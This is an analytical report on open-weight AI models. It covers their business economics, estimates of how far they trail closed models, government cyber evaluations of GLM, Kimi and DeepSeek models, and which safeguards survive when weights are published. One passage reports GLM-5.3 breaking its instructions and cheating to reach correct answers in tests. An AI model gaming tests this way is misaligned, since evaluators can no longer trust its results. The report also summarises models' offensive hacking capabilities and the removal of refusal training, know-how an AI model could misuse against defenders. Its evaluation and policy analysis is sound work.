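A company that hosts a Chinese open-weight model usually pays its developer nothing. Huxiu relays Rhodium's estimate that the main Chinese model businesses have combined annual revenue of about $10.7 billion, against $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. (These figures are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the months differ.) Investors are betting that today's free usage will turn into income. They valued DeepSeek at about 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic.

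The main problem for open-weight developers is paying for the next model, not low prices. DeepSeek's gross margin on selling access to its models was about 83% in July, so the revenue more than covered the cost of serving requests. But MiniMax's gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $20.8 million, about 7% of what it spent on research and development. A closed developer has the same expense but collects money whenever anyone uses its model.

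Moonshot has started looking for a way around this. It wrote its own licence for K3 instead of using a standard one, which Huxiu interprets as an attempt to capture some of the value others create with the model. In August it was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about receiving up to 30% of their revenue from K3. They had yet to agree on how Moonshot could check how much customers had used the model.

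Moonshot was also the only seller of K3 during the ten days before it published the weights, though it was short of computing capacity for most of that time. A longer delay would be worth more to a company with plenty of chips, so developers may become less willing to publish quickly as they get richer.

So far, there is little sign that developers in general are giving up on publishing weights. The new licence and the short delay changed the terms of K3's release, but anyone could still download it. TechNode reported in October that MiniMax had published the weights of its 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash, and Amazon began publishing weights in December. The pressure to stop will grow if investors lose patience, and a developer can stop at any time, though this would affect only its future models.

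### Running a model is a separate problem

The weights are free to download, but running them takes hardware. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 to 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026). All 2.8 trillion parameters must be stored, at about half a byte each, because a mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the weights alone fill 18 chips, so running the model with room for users' text takes three standard eight-chip servers.

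Tom's Hardware concludes that few organizations could run K3 at scale. That is true of a company serving thousands of employees, but running a private copy for one purpose takes far less hardware. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, three rented servers cost $48 an hour. That is too expensive for casual use at home, but a small group that knows how to set up the model could afford it for a few days.

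Smaller models run on much cheaper equipment. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to fit on a consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for video games, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on four measures, including graduate-level science questions and ratings by human users. The analysis, copied on Longterm Wiki, used Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, and models with up to 40 billion parameters. At half a byte each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Small models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, as R1's distilled versions were.

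If the same relationship still holds, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model nearly as good as the best from late 2025 or early 2026. The evidence since then is thin. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. That test can't show that the phone model is as good in general. Meanwhile, the largest open models have become even harder to run at home, since K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1. Anyone who can rent a few servers can use a new capability as soon as it appears in a model of that size, but people with only a gaming computer have to wait until a small enough model has it.

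## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag of open-weight models is the time from when a closed model first reaches a capability level to when an open-weight model first does. Since 2024, the lag has usually been between two and six months on indexes that combine many tests. It has been longer, perhaps eight to ten months, on tests that developers can't see in advance. Estimates differ because analysts use different tests and count the lag in different ways, and all the estimates leave out unreleased models.

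### Counting back from a score

To measure the lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases:

lag = date the open weights appeared − date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the 29 days since.

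Moonshot had been offering K3.1 Pro on its own servers since 24 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of only 53 days. But nobody outside Moonshot could run a private copy until 4 November, so the later date is the right one for questions about misuse.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights appeared in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) gave 27 July as the planned release date. If the weights came out that day and no other open model overtook K3 before K3.1 Pro, the lag had reached 194 days by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day, when K3.1 Pro came out. The average lag from 27 July to 3 November would have been about 145 days, roughly 50% longer than at K3's launch.

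The lag grows between open-weight releases, so its average over time is longer than the lag at launch. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote that every four to six months an open-weight model comes out that makes people say open models have never been closer to the frontier. If each of those releases resets the lag to the same level, the average lag is two to three months longer than the lag at launch.

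The lag also depends on which open models a user will accept. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 on the same index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's weights came out. In early December, an organization that ruled out Chinese models was therefore about six months behind, compared with three months for others.

### One scale from many tests

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models eventually score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. It uses item response theory, a method from education that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams, provided some pupils sat more than one. Those pupils' results show which exam was harder. Epoch AI likewise uses models that took several benchmarks to work out how difficult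 the benchmarks are relative to one another.

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty and each benchmark's slope together, looking for the values that best fit all the scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI fixes the capability scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 72% and a model at 140 should score 25%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 59% and 39%.

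In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed one. If the open model scores 50% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a closed model 8 points higher should score 84%. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, the closed model should score 65%.

The index can't separate models with close scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, which is well within that range, so K2.6 could be as good despite its lower score. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag is four months under this rule, and six months if the open model must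 have the higher score.

### The estimates side by side

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, fits a similar statistical model to results from tests, most of which it runs itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, released the same week as V4 Pro, had roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

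*How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong by the team that runs WeirdML, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks separately instead of merging them into an index. On each one, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each threshold. That gave them about 110 measurements.

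SemiAnalysis argues that each benchmark suits only its own period, so it chose new ones for each of three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). It ran most of the tests itself and measured how long open models took to match the closed models that began each era.

| Source and date | What it covers | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 months, published as "around 3" | 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months |
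| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | 6 months under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | None given in months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | None given in months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Approximate range |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Approximate range |
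| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | Catching up with the first agentic models | 4.8 and 6 months | None given |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Major releases since 2024, at launch | Roughly 2 to 6 months | None given |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The estimate is based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Mozilla calculated that the best closed model could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one could.

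### Why the estimates disagree

Three of these groups measured how long open models took to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released on 12 September 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind at its launch, exactly the time between the two releases. On SemiAnalysis's tests, R1 fell short, and open models caught up only with its May 2025 update, eight and a half months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models still hadn't matched o1-preview's advance on WeirdML after 11 months. The three results are compatible because an open model can catch up on one kind of task long before it does on another.

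CAISI's scores show that the gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the strongest closed model on several of these tests.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
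| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which is within the margin of error, and by 38.4 points on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

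Contamination is one likely reason that open models trail further on private tests than on public ones. Questions from a public benchmark, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can build training tasks that resemble a well-known test. Closed developers can do both too, so contamination explains the difference only if open developers do more of it. Both *How far behind are open models?* and Epoch AI suggest that they probably do, but neither has direct evidence from any developer's training data.

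Saturation also hides differences, because when every model scores above 90%, even a much better one can lead by only a few points. Comparing odds (the share right divided by the share wrong) partly corrects for this. Mythos Preview's odds are 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond, 2.8 times on SWE-Bench Verified and 5.6 times on PortBench. The gap is still by far the largest on PortBench, but it is also large on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that leaves room for improvement. GLM-5.2 trails by a similar margin on ExploitBench, a hard public test of hacking skill. Secrecy therefore can't be the whole explanation, and open models are probably weaker at long, difficult tasks.

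Some features of private tests exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI's private questions pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. *How far behind are open models?* lists all of these problems, which may make the figure of eight to ten months somewhat too high. Bad hosting doesn't explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

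A developer reporting on its own model can choose favourable tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months older, while CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance, found a gap of eight months. Independent analysts also disagree about individual models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4, not just GPT-5.2, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

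Kimi K3's results varied even more from test to test. Axios reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps) in tests by the evaluator Arena. That result helps explain a headline about China erasing America's lead. But on a test of professional knowledge work, Mozilla gives Fable 5 a 92-point Elo lead over K3. If those points work as they do in chess, graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of comparisons.

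The way testers run a model also affects its score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when it measured their capabilities, because a refusal would count as a failure. A tester who left the safeguards on could find a smaller gap, particularly in hacking.

*How far behind are open models?* counts lags in a way that makes them longer than Raschka's, even on the same scores. Suppose closed models first passed 40% on some test in January, 45% in March and 50% in June, and an open model then jumped from 35% to 50% in October. The LessWrong method records lags of nine, seven and four months, which average 6.7. Raschka's method records only the four-month lag. The researchers chose their method to compare recent lags fairly with earlier ones, and it works for that, but their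 figures aren't directly comparable with a lag at launch.

The private tests are probably the better guide to how well an open model will handle unfamiliar work, despite their flaws. SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 scored higher on their own set of public tests. They attributed this partly to the better software around Fable 5 and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

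### Whether the lag is shrinking

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to open models' lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and the line, extended forward from June 2026, reached zero on 3 December, a forecast Dborin didn't believe. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and had barely changed over the whole period. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but they had fallen moderately further behind on most other tests.

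On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind closed models, by Raschka's figure. That figure comes from a different index by the same company, so it isn't an exact test of the forecast, but the lag was far from zero.

SemiAnalysis's finding that the catch-up time halves with each era is weaker than it looks. It rests on three eras with different tests and different starting models. In the reasoning era, catching up took eight and a half months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, close to half that time, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, a reduction of less than a third. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis dates the agentic era from Opus 4.5 because most experts do, and the halving depends on that choice.

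Other evidence suggests that the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* reports that it was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The two groups share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. But few benchmarks have results for all the leading models, so the researchers, with help from Claude, had to judge case by case whether a missing model would have changed the result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes a slight increase, from about three months to four, but this is well within the uncertainty range of the earlier estimate, which extended to 5.3 months.

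Raschka's launch lags for the leading open models show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The gap has also varied widely around its average. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model on Epoch's index until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The evidence since 2024 doesn't show that the gap has widened or narrowed, except in coding, where open models have clearly gained.

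The lag has held steady, but closed models now come out more often. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days in the early scaling era. Users of open models who are four months behind used to miss at most one release and now miss two or three. Each release is probably a smaller improvement than before, since Epoch AI's average gap rose only from 7 to 8 index points.

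### Unreleased models and the choice of lag

All these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders. The leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, as Epoch AI points out, and even the ones they release may have existed for months. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out. On that assumption, Amazon published a model of Fable 5's level 289 days after Anthropic finished training one, and 175 days after Fable 5's release.

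The gap in progress between the two companies is probably less than 289 days, because Amazon also needed time between training Ergo and publishing it. A fair comparison would require the date each developer finished training. Companies seldom disclose those dates, so they are the largest unknown in the measurement, and better benchmarks can't supply them.

How much unreleased models matter depends on the decision. A company choosing between an open and a closed model can ignore them, since it can't buy them. It needs to know the current gap on tasks like its own. Officials who want to know how far one country leads another need to account for unreleased models too. Before K3 came out, American policymakers took comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months, according to Axios. A lead measured between public releases could understate or overstate the real one, depending on which side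 holds back more.

People preparing for misuse need to know how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. Measured lags don't directly predict this, because they describe past catch-ups. Relying on the average is also risky, because if the average lag and the time needed to fix a vulnerability are both four months, an open model that catches up in 64 days will arrive before the fix. A lag measured for the capability of concern is more useful than a general one. In cyber, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months, longer than its general estimate.

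Delaying a model's release helps these defenders only if somebody uses the time to prepare, so keeping the model secret doesn't help them, however long the laboratory waits. A laboratory can give defenders extra months by letting software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their products before the public gets it.

The lag has no bearing on whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish. GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2 no matter how much the best models improve, so a developer or regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous has to test what the model itself can do.

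## The gap in cyber and biological capabilities

An average lag can be a poor guide to danger because models improve faster at some things than others. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models overall, but CAISI judged it about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A forecast based on the overall lag would have been about two months late in predicting when open models would reach that level of hacking ability.

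A lag in months also doesn't show how much closed models improved during those months. If open models stay five months behind, their users gain little after slow progress and a great deal after a sudden advance. Closed models suddenly improved at hacking in April 2026, and open models had largely matched that improvement by November.

### Single skills and whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tracked the hacking ability of open models internally during 2025. It published its first comparison in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

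One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years' experience and 8 need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2's average success rate was close to those of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. The rates were close at all four levels, though eight tasks are too few to show small differences at the expert level.

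The other part was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

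DeepSeek's V4-Pro did much worse on the network than its results on short tasks suggested. It matched the five-month-older Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new.

UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Why a model stalls affects who could misuse it. The four-month lag is probably the relevant one for a skilled attacker, who could do the planning and use the model for single steps, while a novice needs the model to do everything.

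Both lags are at or below the short end of the six-to-ten-month range that AISI found in earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence comes from only two new models.

Open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so real costs may differ. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, but that helps only if the runs don't all stall at the same step.

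The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms, so they would probably do worse against a company that monitors its systems. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A criminal group with one model and plenty of time could make that effort.

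CAISI's scores show how far closed models had pulled ahead of GLM-5.2 by the time it came out:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CTF Archive is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

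### Kimi K3 and the 76.2% average

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 before its weights were public and published the results on 23 July 2026 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

The 76.2% figure is an average over several closed models, which Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, describes as unnamed. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% two weeks earlier, so the average probably covers newer and stronger models. The two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the later set, but that is far too small a change to explain the 19-point difference. The institutes also switched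 off the closed models' outer safeguards, so 76.2% measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

The scores also include partial successes. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code, which is the most serious because it can let the attacker take over the target. The leading US models reached this level for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and K3 reached it for none. For an attacker who needs a complete exploit, K3 was therefore further behind than the scores suggest.

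K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. No model had done that before April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed three runs out of ten. GPT-5.5 then completed two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). K3's first success came less than four months after Mythos Preview's, but by July the two best closed models were finishing six and seven runs out of ten.

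Ten runs are too few to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 30% one. An attacker may also need only one success. If each run has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten runs and 90% in 22. Attacks on a real company wouldn't be independent, because staff who noticed the first failure might block the rest. TechInformed similarly points out that the completed run showed K3 could finish this path under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack corporate networks. The institutes limited their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" to which K3 had already been given access.

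They also called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed them to run only some of their tests, and they based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so the rating had a wider margin of error than those of other models.

### GLM-5.3 and real software

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Epoch AI gave it 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of its capabilities index, the highest score of any open-weight model as of October. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry therefore put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

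Epoch AI measured the lag back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. The first closed models to score above 160 came out in April, so the lag when GLM-5.3 was released was between four and five months. That is within AISI's range and close to Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability. Epoch AI's cyber figure is therefore weak evidence that open models take longer to catch up in hacking than in other fields.

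By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 on the index, though Epoch AI warns that some index scores come from only a few tests. The choice of tests misled analysts when they first compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks they used were already close to the maximum, so the results understated how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Epoch AI found the larger gap once harder tests were available.

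Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Without any new pretraining, its models' hacking ability rose from roughly the level of Opus 4.6 to nearly that of GPT-5.5 in about two months. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different tests, but it suggests that a developer can considerably improve a model's hacking ability in post-training, the cheaper stage of training.

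Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits this way. They add that CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

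Researchers at Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a rival model, tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model compromised six recent releases of the Firefox browser before the relevant fixes had reached users. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Firefox has about 200 million users, so this result is much closer to real harm than a score on a simulated network. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, already knew about the flaws, and the experiment doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can find new ones.

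Some of GLM-5.3's test results may be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the AI security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, it broke its instructions and got some answers by cheating. A tester who checks only the final answer would count those as successes. This is less of a concern for the Firefox result, because compromising the browser is a success however the model does it.

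### Kimi K3.1 Pro and better-protected networks

Once several models could finish The Last Ones, AISI needed harder tests. It built a series of better-protected networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares Moonshot's newest open-weight model with a closed model from June on three of them. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results of the individual runs:

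| Network | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a network with antivirus and other basic protection; 23 steps | Finished 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 | Finished 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, with no login details; machines have current security updates | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none; best run reached step 21 |
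| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no planted route | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

These numbers don't show that K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. AISI says that with 10 to 12 runs it can't rule out modest differences in either direction. AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it and Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. Faisal puts the time between the two models at about four and a half months.

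The result is surprising because Moonshot said when it introduced K3.1 Pro in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Either the reduction was too small to prevent K3.1 Pro from matching Mythos 5 on these networks, or it affected other skills. This time AISI didn't test exploit development, which was K3's weakest area and a likely place for the reduction to show.

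A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. On the first network it succeeded three times in ten, so if failed runs cost the same, each success cost about $140 including the failures. An attacker would get this price only on a network as undefended as the simulated one. AISI's simulations again had no people or software responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alerts. The first two networks also contained a planted route for the model to find, and none of the three included cloud services, which many real companies use.

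Closed frontier models were far ahead by then, as results on the Zero Energy network show. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the Astra models finished it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a route into the network, so the Astra models found their own. K3.1 Pro can attack a small network with a known kind of weakness, but so far it hasn't broken into a well-secured one.

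### A steady lag and a rising level of ability

In months, the gap has changed little since early 2026:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | UK AISI's internal tests | Not published | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
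| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months in October; 4 to 5 at release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

Open models have become much better at hacking. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. K3 finished it once in July, and by November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which can sometimes get past antivirus software and take over a better-protected network.

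Open models can improve sharply while their lag behind closed models stays the same. If the lag is always about five months, open models repeat each advance of the closed frontier about five months later and at the same pace. The jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April should then have reached open models around September, and GLM-5.3 came out in August and K3.1 Pro in autumn. In July, AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat that jump. They have now done so, at least for attacks on simulated networks. It is less certain that they have caught up in exploit development, because the evidence there comes mainly from GLM-5.3.

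According to Faisal, AISI thinks that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027. If they do, anyone could download a model that can break into networks with no known weakness. Defenders would have about as long to prepare as before, but for a more serious threat.

### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. AISI's July study covers only hacking, and the institute warns against using it to judge other abilities. AISI's December study used only simulated networks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than US models did, which reflects its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

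SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This roughly agrees with the government's results on hacking, so it would be unwise to assume that open models are far behind in biology. But "a few months" is too vague to compare with AISI's figures, and one comparison of one open model can't show a trend.

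General science tests also suggest a small gap. CAISI tested models on FrontierScience, using short-answer questions from science olympiads in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. The GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scores are within each other's margins of error. But the test doesn't focus on pathogens, and a model can answer biology questions well without being much help to someone trying to misuse biology.

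Written tests are weak evidence of how much a model can help someone do biology in practice, because they leave out the physical work. Making a biological weapon would take materials, equipment, practical skill and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong. A model's score on written questions doesn't measure how well it can make up for a novice's lack of experience. An attack on a network, by contrast, takes place entirely on computers, so AISI can build a copy of the network and see whether a model can attack it successfully.

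A model with a high score can also be unreliable over a long project. If it answers each question correctly 90% of the time and a project depends on 20 separate answers, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An expert might catch the mistakes, but a novice often couldn't. The 12% figure is too low in one respect, because a person can ask again after a failure and use the model to work out what went wrong. Most written tests don't measure that kind of help either, so their scores could overstate or understate how useful a model would be.

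A trial with novices would be stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use either a model or only ordinary internet access, then compare how well the two groups did at harmless laboratory work. Such a trial can take months to plan and run, and Z.ai replaced its best open model after about two months, so the results could easily describe an outdated model. The researchers would also have to use a copy of the model without its safety training, because a determined person could remove that training.

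## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Developers of closed models add several protections beyond refusal training, most of which stop working when someone runs the weights on a private machine. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans all require control over who uses the model, as UK AISI pointed out in its July 2026 study of hacking.

### The layers in order

| Layer | What it does on a closed model | When a stranger runs the weights |
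|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes dangerous text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it | Still works, unless the user supplies the missing information |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Works until the user removes it |
| Input and output classifiers | Screen each request and each answer with a separate program | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
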